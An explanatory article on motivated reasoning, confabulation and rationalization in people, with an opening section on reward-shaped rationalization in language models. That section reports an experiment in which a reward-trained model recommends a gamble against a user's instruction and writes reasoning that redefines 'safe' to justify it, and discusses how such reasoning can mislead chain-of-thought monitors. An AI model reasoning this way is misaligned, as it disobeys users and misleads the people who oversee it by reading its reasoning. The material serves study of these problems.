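# Motivated Reasoning and Confabulation in People, and Reward-Shaped Rationalization in AI Models

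## What are motivated reasoning, confabulation and rationalization?

Motivated reasoning, confabulation and rationalization are ways in which the reasons people give for a belief, choice or action differ from its actual causes. Psychologists have documented all three in people for more than half a century. Since about 2023, artificial intelligence researchers have also applied the terms to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train many of these models with rewards, which make high-scoring responses more likely in future. Researchers now want to know whether such training can bias the written reasoning toward conclusions that the rewards favoured, much as a wish can bias a person's reasoning.

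Take a model whose trainers gave it a high score whenever it recommended a gamble over a sure thing. A user now gives it a written instruction to recommend the safe option. One path may hold treasure or nothing at all, and the other is certain to hold something useful. The model recommends the treasure path, and its reasoning explains that this is really the safe choice, since the only serious danger is missing out. (The case is a simplified one, after an experiment by Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*.)

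The user sees an argument and a recommendation. To tell what kind of argument it is, the user would have to ask what determined the conclusion, when that happened, and whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

### The four terms

In motivated reasoning, a person prefers a conclusion on grounds other than the evidence, and this preference biases how they search for reasons and weigh them. The classic account is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of the psychological experiments. It contrasts accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, with directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, and conclude in good faith that they are likely to succeed. But people are not free to believe whatever they like. They look for a case that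 would persuade a neutral observer, and if they cannot build one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. So they have the preference before they start reasoning, but reach the conclusion only as they reason. The reasons they state may well be the reasons that moved them, but they leave out the bias in how those reasons came to mind because they are unaware of it.

Kunda defines motivation as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and sets aside how the mind represents it. For an AI model, training that makes one conclusion more likely regardless of the evidence is enough to count as motivation, so we don't need to decide whether the model wants anything.

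Post-hoc rationalization is producing reasons to support a conclusion that something else has already determined. In rational action, beliefs and desires lead to the act. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes rationalization as the reverse: a person acts, then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible. In Cushman's example, someone shoots a man and concludes from this that the man was a threat. A published reply, *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020), disputes that this is the typical form of rationalization, which is a good reason to keep the qualifier "post-hoc" for cases where the conclusion did come first.

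A reason someone thinks of after acting can still be a good reason. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, gives the example of walking past a beggar in icy rain, seeing a friend stop to give money, and then thinking that the beggar would only have spent it on drugs. A person could offer this as a justification while admitting that they actually walked past because of the cold and the bother of finding a wallet. Few people admit this. They present the justification as the reason they acted, and on Jefferson's account the rationalization is then also a confabulation.

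Confabulation is a false account of why one did something, given without intent to deceive. The term comes from clinical work with patients who have damaged memories. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, who has been married for thirty years but says it has been four months. When asked how he already has four children, he says they are adopted, and he believes it.

Healthy people confabulate too, and it can be hard to tell when. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who each pick the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, and who all explain that it was the brightest. Sylvia really did believe it was brighter and chose it for that. Her belief is false, but her account of her choice is accurate. Roberto picked it because of where it lay, without knowing this, and sincerely gives brightness as the cause, so Roberto confabulates. Swati also chose by position, but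 takes the question as a request for a good reason rather than for a cause, and supplies one. The three answers are word for word the same, and only the history of each choice tells them apart. (Bortolotti would define confabulation by its lack of grounding in evidence, since an uninformed guess can turn out true by luck. In practice most confabulations are false as well.)

Deliberate deception differs in what the speaker knows and intends. Dictionaries define lying as making a false statement with the intention to deceive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, no definition is universally accepted and this one has numerous problems. But the intention to deceive separates a liar from Henry and Roberto, who believe what they say. Someone who lies about a choice has one reason in mind and states another to mislead the listener.

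The gambling model could fall under any of the four terms, and as with the shoppers, the words could be identical in each case. If its reward history biases how it weighs considerations as it writes, but a strong enough consideration on the other side would still change the recommendation, the model is engaged in motivated reasoning. If the recommendation was in place before the first written word, the model has a pre-committed answer and its argument is a post-hoc rationalization. If the user later asks why it chose the gamble, and it replies that it had compared the dangers when no such comparison affected the choice, the reply is confabulation, provided nothing in the model amounts to an intent to mislead. Deception would require the model to represent internally that the gamble breaks the instruction, and to write the argument in order to hide this.

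### How a language model comes to write its reasons

A language model is a very large network of simple calculations that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It adds that piece to the text and repeats the process. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before its final answer, either because it is prompted to work in steps or because it learned to do so in training. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, calculates that 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

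Each step a model writes becomes input for the next, so the steps can help produce the answer. But the model can also draw on the whole prompt and its training at every step. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question, a model may answer 32 without mentioning where the figure came from.

Researchers have turned this into a standard experiment, the hint test. They pose the same question with and without a hint pointing to one answer, then check whether the hint changes the model's answer and whether that influence appears in its reasoning. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) calls a response "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted answer, "resistant" if it keeps its original answer, and "aligned" if it gives the hinted answer with or without the hint. "Motivated" here describes only the change in answer. The change does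 not by itself establish that the model searched for reasons in a slanted way, which is what the word means in psychology.

In a related experiment, the swap test, the experimenter tells a person or a model that they chose the option they rejected, and records whether they object or defend that option. Researchers first ran the test on people, who sometimes fail to notice the switch, which psychologists call choice blindness, and even give reasons for the choice they never made.

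Reward training usually comes after a model has learned to predict large amounts of existing text. The model writes several responses to a question, and a scorer, which may be a person, another model or a simple checking program, rates them. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Howe and Carroll had their model write sixteen responses to each question and trained it on the best and the worst. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on the final answer or result, so a fair weighing of the risks and a biased one earn the same score if both end in choosing the gamble. Training still changes the reasoning, because the model produces the reasoning and the answer as one continuous text, and whatever reasoning tends to come before a rewarded answer also becomes more likely.

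As a model reads and writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. These activations contain the results of the model's computation so far. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from them. Researchers collect activations from many runs and label each run, for example by whether a hint changed the answer. They fit the classifier to these examples and test it on questions not used for fitting. Mirtaheri and Belkin apply probes to activations from just before the chain of thought starts and from when it ends. If a probe succeeds at the earlier point, the activations contained information about the coming answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

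A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their own probes detect play any causal role. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a direction (a fixed pattern of increases and decreases) to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. If adding a supposed "prefer the gamble" direction makes the model recommend more gambles, that is evidence that the direction can influence the choice.

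### Faithful reasoning can still be motivated

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reports what actually produced the answer. It differs from correctness and persuasiveness. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model can reach a right answer and present a fictitious derivation of it, and that a fully faithful chain of thought can contain flawed reasoning.

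Howe and Carroll also distinguish faithfulness from motivation. Reasoning is faithful if the text matches the process behind it, and motivated if a favoured conclusion biased that process. Either can occur without the other, so there are four combinations. The choice between the two paths can illustrate all four if we vary the model's training and what happens inside it.

| | Genuine: no favoured conclusion bends the weighing | Motivated: a favoured conclusion bends the weighing |
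|---|---|---|
| Faithful: the text reports what produced the answer | The model compares a certain find with the chance of finding nothing, recommends the sure path because of that comparison, and writes the comparison down. | The model writes that the treasure path is the more appealing, stretches "safe" to mean "unlikely to cause regret", and recommends the gamble. The stretched reading really did carry the answer. |
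| Unfaithful: the text reports something else | The model writes a careful and fair comparison in favour of the sure path. The answer came from a learned shortcut, which picks any option described as "certain". | The reward history fixed the gamble as the answer before the first word. The model then writes a slanted comparison of the dangers, which had no effect on the answer. |

Whether reasoning can be both faithful and motivated depends on what faithfulness requires. Barez and colleagues name four criteria. The written steps must make a difference to the answer (causal relevance), and the answer must depend on the reasoning given (causal dependence). The text must disclose every critical cause (completeness), and its steps should meet the proper standards of reasoning (soundness). If soundness were required, motivated reasoning could never count as faithful. Barez and colleagues are inconsistent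 on this point. They say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly, but then describe all four criteria as jointly necessary.

Completeness is the harder standard to meet. The model's trained preference for gambles is a critical cause of its recommendation, so a chain of thought that never mentions this preference is incomplete, even if it records the later steps exactly. In one of Howe and Carroll's transcripts, the model does disclose a preference. It writes that it wants the risky path and finds the idea of hidden treasure exciting, then turns to the principles in its instructions. The disclosure is partly a result of the prompt, which had asked the model to begin with what it wanted. When no preference appears in the text, it seems fairer to call the chain of thought faithful about the steps but incomplete about what influenced them. The same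 applies to the hopeful student who remembers mostly successes.

Howe and Carroll's distinction is conceptual. They did not measure faithfulness in their models, so their experiment does not establish which transcripts, if any, were both faithful and motivated.

The distinction matters in practice because people increasingly read chains of thought to decide whether to trust a model's answer or action. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had a language model classify them by how heavily they relied on it. In 21.7% of the papers, the main method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's internal computation. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous (14 of 35 papers on medical AI and 14 of 37 on autonomous systems), though these counts are small.

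Developers also use chains of thought for monitoring, in which a person or a second model reads the reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Most of the worry has been about unfaithful text, and developers could in principle give a monitor only chains that had passed a test of faithfulness. The gambling model might pass such a test because its text could report its reasoning accurately, but a reader who trusted that text would still wrongly conclude that the treasure path was the safe one.

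## How do people reason toward a conclusion they want?

People stretch ambiguous words to support conclusions they want, much as the gambling model stretched the word "safe" to support its recommendation. Many people think they are above average on a wide range of traits. Kunda describes experiments by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, who found that this happens more with ambiguous traits than with clearly defined ones. Each person can define sensitivity, for example, in a way that makes them more sensitive than average. When the experimenters supplied a specific definition of each trait, the tendency shrank.

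### Kunda's account

The hopeful student who remembers mostly successes has a directional goal. According to Kunda, the student may also combine these memories into new beliefs that further support the desired conclusion, without noticing that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

People process information more carefully when they want to be accurate. In a simulated murder trial, Philip Tetlock found that people who were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict were less swayed by whichever evidence came first. Telling people afterwards had no effect, so the goal seems to change how people take in information, not just how cautiously they report a judgement.

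More direct evidence for biased memory search comes from experiments by Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong. They led some students to believe that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was, then asked for memories of their own behaviour. Students who thought well of introversion listed more memories of introverted behaviour and tended to list them first. In a second experiment, they also produced such memories faster. The speed matters because a student who only wanted to look introverted could choose which memories to report, but would have less control over how quickly they came. Experimenters in this research also usually asked for the memories before asking what people thought of themselves, which makes it less likely that people produced the memories to justify a view they had already stated. Kunda still calls the case for biased search "by no means ironclad", because the evidence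 was limited in quantity and breadth.

The same experiments show how far a wish can take someone. Extraverts who had heard introversion praised described themselves as somewhat less extraverted, but still as far more extraverted than introverts did. In a classic experiment from 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith induced people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable and exciting. Afterwards these people rated it at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, where the starting point was about −0.45. They had come to like the task a little, and nowhere near as much as they had said. Kunda infers that people consult what they already believe when they form the new attitude, and that this holds them back. (The result could also be a compromise between wanting a new attitude and wanting to keep the old one, as Kunda admits.)

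Kunda suggests that a wish may bias a memory search only by determining which question a person asks. Someone who would like to be extraverted asks "Am I extraverted?", and people who test an idea tend to look for cases that fit it. Snyder and Cantor found this tendency even in people who had no stake in the answer. Their participants read a long account of a person's behaviour and, some days later, judged whether that person would suit a particular job. They reported more extraverted facts when the job was an extraverted one, and more introverted facts when it was introverted. Kunda thinks a wish may do more than set the first question, for instance by making people ask one favourable question after another. But if that is all it does, a reasoner without feelings could show the same bias if something made it start from one question rather than its opposite.

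### Can I believe it, or must I?

Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the best-known experiment on unwelcome evidence, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 24 firm supporters who thought it deterred murder and 24 firm opponents who thought it did not. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a preference for one method could not explain the results.

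The students saw each study's result first, and then its procedure together with criticisms and replies. They rated how well the researchers had done the study on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, reproduce the average ratings:

| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents of the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding that it deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
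| Study finding that it does not | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. The students raised sensible complaints, such as a small sample or a missing control, but whether they raised them depended on the result.

Before reading the criticisms, both groups shifted their views in the direction of the evidence. Opponents who had seen only the result of the favourable study reported moving 0.4 points toward the death penalty. After reading the details and criticisms, they reported that the same study had moved them 0.9 points against it. By the end, supporters said they had become more supportive by 1.5 points and opponents more opposed by 1.7, though everyone had read the same mix of evidence. Kunda concludes that people refute undesirable evidence when they can and otherwise accept it. Because the researchers supplied the criticisms, the experiment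 could not show whether the students would have found the flaws themselves.

The difference in ratings has held up well. Guess and Coppock ran the original procedure on 118 people online in 2014. Supporters rated the favourable study 3.24 points better conducted than the unfavourable one, and opponents rated the other study better by 2.81 points. The polarization is much more doubtful. The students in the original experiment estimated how much their own views had changed, and later researchers who measured attitudes before and after mostly found no polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, describe polarization as real but infrequent. The original experiment also had no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence.

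Ditto and Lopez (1992) looked at people's behaviour as well as their ratings, which depend on what people are willing to say. In one experiment, people turned over cards with information about a student before judging him. If they liked him, they kept looking for something good to say. If they disliked him, they "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day", as the psychologist Dan Gilbert put it, quoted in Decision Science News. In another experiment, people tested their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency with a paper strip that never changed colour. Some believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who faced the bad result waited longer before accepting that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it.

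According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they welcome and "Must I believe this?" about one they don't. They can usually answer yes to the first question, because they can find some support for almost any claim, and no to the second, because almost any body of evidence has a flaw. Either standard can be reasonable, and American courts use a strict one in criminal trials and a looser one in civil trials. The reasoning is motivated when people choose the standard according to whether they like the conclusion.

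A stricter standard should make people better at finding exceptions. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) tested this with a well-known logic puzzle in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must pick the cards they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel always has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Only about 20% of people get this right. Most of the rest leave out the 7, and offering money for a correct answer does little to help.

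Dawson and colleagues used a questionnaire to sort 44 students into high and low "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. Each student then chose which cards to turn over to test a randomly assigned rule about a group of monks and rabbis. The rule was either that everyone high in lability had died early or that everyone low in it had. Of the students whose rule implied an early death for people like themselves, 46% chose the right cards, compared with 10% of those whose rule implied it for the other group.

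A second experiment used stereotypes that the 80 participants had themselves suggested, such as "All women are bad drivers." Of those testing an unflattering rule about their own group, 52% chose correctly, compared with 16% of everyone else. Only 14% of those testing a flattering rule about their own group chose correctly, so familiarity with the subject was not enough. In both experiments, the difference came almost entirely from whether participants chose the card that people usually overlook, the one that could reveal an exception.

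In these experiments, wanting a particular conclusion made people reason more accurately. A correct answer, or even a correct method, is therefore no evidence that the reasoner was impartial. The students who solved the puzzle might well have accepted a rule they wanted to be true without checking it.

Telling people to be fair does not seem to help much. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, returned to the death penalty studies and tried two kinds of instruction. Kunda reports that telling people to be objective and unbiased changed nothing. The bias disappeared when people asked themselves how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. This fits the idea that they had never asked themselves that question before.

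### Could an unbiased person do the same?

Someone who tests the rule that all women are bad drivers might look for exceptions because she hopes it is false, or because she already has good grounds to think so. People do somewhat better on the card puzzle when they have reason to doubt the rule, even if they have no stake in it. The effects of hope and prior belief are hard to separate in most of the experiments above, because people usually already believe what they want to be true.

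Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much prior beliefs can explain:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more likely you think a claim is to be true than false before you see the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio after you see it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

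Suppose Maya is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder (odds of 4 to 1), and Tom is 20% sure (odds of 1 to 4). They read one study that finds deterrence and one that doesn't. If both give the first study a likelihood ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of 1/2, the studies cancel out, and Maya and Tom keep their original beliefs. In this case, different starting beliefs alone do not make people polarize.

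Now suppose that Maya trusts the first study more and Tom trusts the second more, because of what each already knows about research methods. Maya gives the studies ratios of 3 and 2/3, and her odds become 4 × 3 × 2/3 = 8, or 89%. Tom gives them 3/2 and 1/3, and his odds become 1/4 × 3/2 × 1/3 = 1/8, or 11%. Both have read the same two studies and followed the rule exactly, yet they are further apart than before. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that polarization of this kind is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

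The difference in trust can itself come from the prior belief. Suppose Maya and Tom both start out thinking that a study is equally likely to be sound or worthless, and that sound studies are right 90% of the time and worthless ones half the time. Maya, who is 80% confident that there is a deterrent effect, would expect a sound study to report no deterrence with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and a worthless one with probability 0.5. When a study does report this, her confidence that it is sound falls from 50% to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34%. The same calculation for Tom gives 60%. Maya is right to trust the study less because it disagrees with her. Given her prior belief, a worthless study is more likely than a sound one to report no deterrence.

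Maya should still move toward the study's conclusion. Averaged over the two possibilities, the report has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7, which lowers her probability from 80% to about 63% and Tom's from 20% to about 10%. The most reliable result of the death penalty experiment is that people rate the same study differently. Maya and Tom do this too, though neither wants a particular conclusion, so that result alone doesn't show motivated reasoning. People moving further apart after seeing the same evidence would be harder to explain this way, but later researchers had trouble replicating that result.

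In a 1987 experiment, Kunda tried to separate the effect of motives from that of prior beliefs. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but heavy and light caffeine consumers among the men did not differ. Men presumably hold much the same beliefs about caffeine, so the difference among women seems to come from having something to lose. It appeared only when the article called the risks serious. A critic could reply that women who drink a lot of coffee know from experience that it hasn't seriously harmed them. But that reply needs a special assumption about one group, and Kunda argues more generally that explaining every such experiment without motives takes a great many special assumptions.

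Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised the objection again in 2020, against experiments on political reasoning. A common design describes the same study to everyone and switches only its conclusion, so that some readers find it politically welcome and others do not. But switching the conclusion also changes how well the study fits what readers already believe, so even with random assignment, the experimenter has changed two things at once.

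The political scientist Andrew Little has examined how to distinguish motivated reasoning from unbiased reasoning that starts from different prior beliefs. Some forms of motivated reasoning are very hard to detect. Suppose a wish doubles someone's odds on a claim, whatever the evidence. Their odds are then 2 × prior odds × likelihood ratio, the same as those of an unbiased person whose prior odds were twice as high. An experimenter can't tell these two people apart by watching how they respond to new evidence. The experimenter can detect a wish if it changes how much weight someone gives a particular piece of evidence, and if they know how much weight an unbiased person would give it.

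Michael Thaler found a way to know this in an experiment published in 2024. People first estimated the answer to a factual question on a politically charged subject, giving a number that they thought the truth was equally likely to lie above or below. They then received a message saying that the truth was above or below their estimate. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always told the opposite, and they had to say how likely it was that the truthful source had sent it. By their own estimates, both sources were equally likely to send "above", so the message carried no information about which source had sent it. (If Maya in the example above starts at 50%, her trust in the study stays at 50% too.) People nevertheless trusted the source more when its message suited their politics. Prior beliefs about the question cannot explain this, as long as people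 reported their estimates honestly.

So the objection succeeds against many of the classic experiments individually, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. To demonstrate motivated reasoning, an experimenter has to work out what an unbiased reasoner with the same beliefs would have done, then show that participants did something different.

### Why would people reason this way?

False beliefs usually harm the person who holds them, so it is puzzling that people are prone to wishful ones. Some explanations are based on how these beliefs affect other people. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because this makes them better at deceiving others. Sincerely believing a false story spares a person the liar's risk of giving the lie away and the mental strain of keeping two stories apart.

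The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that a mistaken belief is self-deception only if the accurate belief is also somewhere in the person's mind. He also rejected the idea that overconfidence is useful for motivating people. He argued that if bold action is beneficial, a mind would do better to accept lower odds of success than to overestimate them.

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), propose that the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments. Listeners guard against being misled, so speakers they don't already trust have to offer reasons. Mercier and Sperber see confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for what one already thinks, as a normal result of reasoning adapted to this task. The bias causes trouble mostly when people reason alone, with no one to challenge them. They also distinguish an argument from the process that led someone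 to its conclusion, and the steps of the two need not match.

In his reply *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), Evans accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but holds that people then used it for reflective thinking and decisions with serious consequences. The online essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* questions whether a theory based on negotiating with others would have predicted much of the motivated reasoning we see, though it accepts that the theory fits some cases. For example, someone who promises to collect their partner but stays talking for two hours will find it easier to defend staying if they have first convinced themselves that it was justified.

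Evolutionary stories of this kind are difficult to test, but one part of them, the idea that having to argue for a position makes people believe it, is easier to test. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied this at international debating competitions, where organizers assign debaters to sides at random, so the two sides should not differ in their prior beliefs. Debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured their assigned side and became more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the payment for accurate answers was ten times larger.

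Random assignment addresses much of the Bayesian objection, but it doesn't explain how the debaters persuaded themselves. They may have looked for points in their own favour while preparing, and found some. If so, their mistake was to treat a one-sided collection as a fair sample, which is very close to the illusion of objectivity that Kunda describes. The finding shows that people can come to favour a conclusion because a task assigns it to them, even if they had no earlier attachment to it. It does not show that the bias evolved because it helps people persuade others.

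### What can an experimenter measure?

Kunda's theory describes what happens in a person's mind, but the experiments measure behaviour, and most of the measures would work on any reasoner that can answer questions.

Unequal standards are the easiest to look for. The experimenter keeps a study's method fixed, reverses its result, and checks whether the reasoner judges the method differently. Recording individual criticisms as well as the overall rating is useful, because a reasoner that objects to a sample of 50 only when it dislikes the finding has applied two standards, even if the objection is fair on its own.

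People can show unequal effort in how long they work on a claim, how many cards they turn over in an experiment, or whether they repeat a test. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments against their beliefs and produced more refutations of them. But long and thorough reasoning can still be biased. In a study Kunda describes, the people who cared most about whether to raise the drinking age to 21 thought about the arguments more thoroughly and also found more fault with the opposing side. It is therefore useful to compare the effort that the same reasoner spends on welcome and unwelcome claims.

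Selective search affects which evidence and arguments people consider at all. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found that people who could choose what to read about a political issue preferred sources on their own side. When people reason from memory, experimenters can record which considerations they bring up first and which they never bring up, as in the experiments on memories of introverted behavior.

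An unbiased reasoner could show any of these patterns if the unwelcome claim were also less plausible. Good experiments are therefore designed to change which conclusion the reasoner favours without changing how plausible it is. This is hard with people because researchers cannot randomly assign lifelong wishes. Developers can train two copies of the same language model with rewards for opposite conclusions, but they would still have to check that the training had not taught the copies different facts.

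## How well do people know why they chose what they chose?

Researchers could study motivated reasoning more quickly by asking people whether a wish had influenced them, but this would only be useful if people know what influences them. To test whether they do, an experimenter needs an independent way of knowing why a person made a choice. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes a technique stage magicians use, called forcing, in which the performer steers a spectator to one option and the spectator reports having chosen freely. Psychologists have similarly arranged the cause of a choice, or secretly changed its result, and compared the person's explanation with what actually happened.

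### The stocking experiment

Bortolotti's three shoppers are based on Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with 52 passers-by, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). People judged the rightmost of the four identical pairs of stockings to be the best quality almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether it might have mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried look.

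Nisbett and Wilson found similar errors in a word-association experiment. They had 81 students memorize word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later name a detergent. Memorizing related pairs doubled the frequency of answers such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

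People also named causes that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched in quiet.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people make these errors because, when asked why they did or felt something, they apply a general theory about what usually causes what instead of remembering how they decided. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may have asked themselves why people enjoy parties. This feels like looking inward, and it gives the right answer whenever the true cause is also the obvious one.

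If this is correct, an outsider with the same general theories should do just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job application from a would-be counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers made four judgements about her, then said how much each detail had influenced each judgement. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how much such details would influence the judgements. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

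| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with the actual effects | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers knew what had affected their judgement of her intelligence, but so did people who had judged nobody. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports had little to do with the actual effects and still agreed with the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. (Each correlation rests on only five details, so the exact values are imprecise.)

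Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also accept that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies do not show that people could never report their mental processes accurately.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised a more basic problem in 1978. Each reader saw only one version of the application, so none of them could observe the effect of the spilled coffee, which is a difference between readers who saw that detail and readers who didn't. Smith and Miller thought psychologists should ask when people can report their mental processes, rather than whether they can.

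Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right about why they chose. If people examine the stockings from left to right and switch to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the last, they will tend to choose a pair on the right, but they make each decision on quality. Position affects the result only by setting the order of comparison, so "I chose on quality" would be true. They would still be wrong if they said the chosen pair was better, which was Sylvia's mistake in Bortolotti's example. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptical readings of the stocking case are mistaken about what we should expect introspection to reveal.

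Another weakness is that the experiment identifies a cause only for the group. Even if position had no influence, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair by chance. Nobody can tell which of the people who picked it were influenced by position and therefore gave a false explanation.

### Split brains and damaged memories

The cause of one person's choice is clearer in some neurological patients. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half sees the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left half can speak.

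Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one such patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, which his left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not seen. When they asked why he had chosen those pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

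Gazzaniga calls the left-hemisphere system that produces such explanations "the interpreter", and thinks everyone has one. The patient's answer shows that a person can explain an action fluently without access to its cause, but not how often this happens in people whose hemispheres are connected.

Doctors also see confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and in some patients who ignore one side of space after a brain injury. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) point out in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that these patients' statements often conflict with plain facts, as Henry's did when he said he had been married for four months. Healthy people's explanations are usually plausible, so researchers need explanations they know are false to compare them with.

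### Swapped faces

Using a card trick, researchers were able to collect explanations from healthy people that were known to be false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards, each hiding a second card that showed the opposite face. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid what appeared to be the chosen one across the table. On some trials it was the hidden card, which showed the face the participant had just rejected. The participant picked it up and explained the choice while looking at it.

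Each person saw 15 pairs and explained six of their choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped. Unlike in the stocking experiment, the researchers knew what each person had chosen, so they could identify some false explanations without knowing the real reasons. For example, if someone chose a blonde woman and then said "I chose her because she had dark hair", the explanation must be false.

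How many people noticed depends on what counts as noticing. The researchers first counted any sign at the time, such as saying that the faces had changed or that something had gone wrong. By this measure, people detected 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. (The total leaves out two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly.)

After the last pair, the researchers asked everyone increasingly specific questions about whether anything had seemed odd, and finally told them about the swaps. Those who said they had noticed something like this could pick out the pictures they suspected. The researchers counted every correct pick, even from people who had also picked unswapped pictures. Even with these later detections, the total was no more than 26%. If the interview had stopped after the first general question, it would have added only one detection.

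People who had unlimited time to choose noticed the swaps more often than those given two or five seconds. People noticed swaps no more often when the two faces looked very different than when they looked similar. Of those who missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed if the faces had been swapped. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them, so the low detection rates apply to people who have no reason to be suspicious.

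Some explanations could only be about the face in the participant's hand, like the one about dark hair. Others fit only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many were too general to classify because they mentioned something like a nose or a personality, which could apply to either face. Independent raters who did not know which choices were real scored every explanation for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

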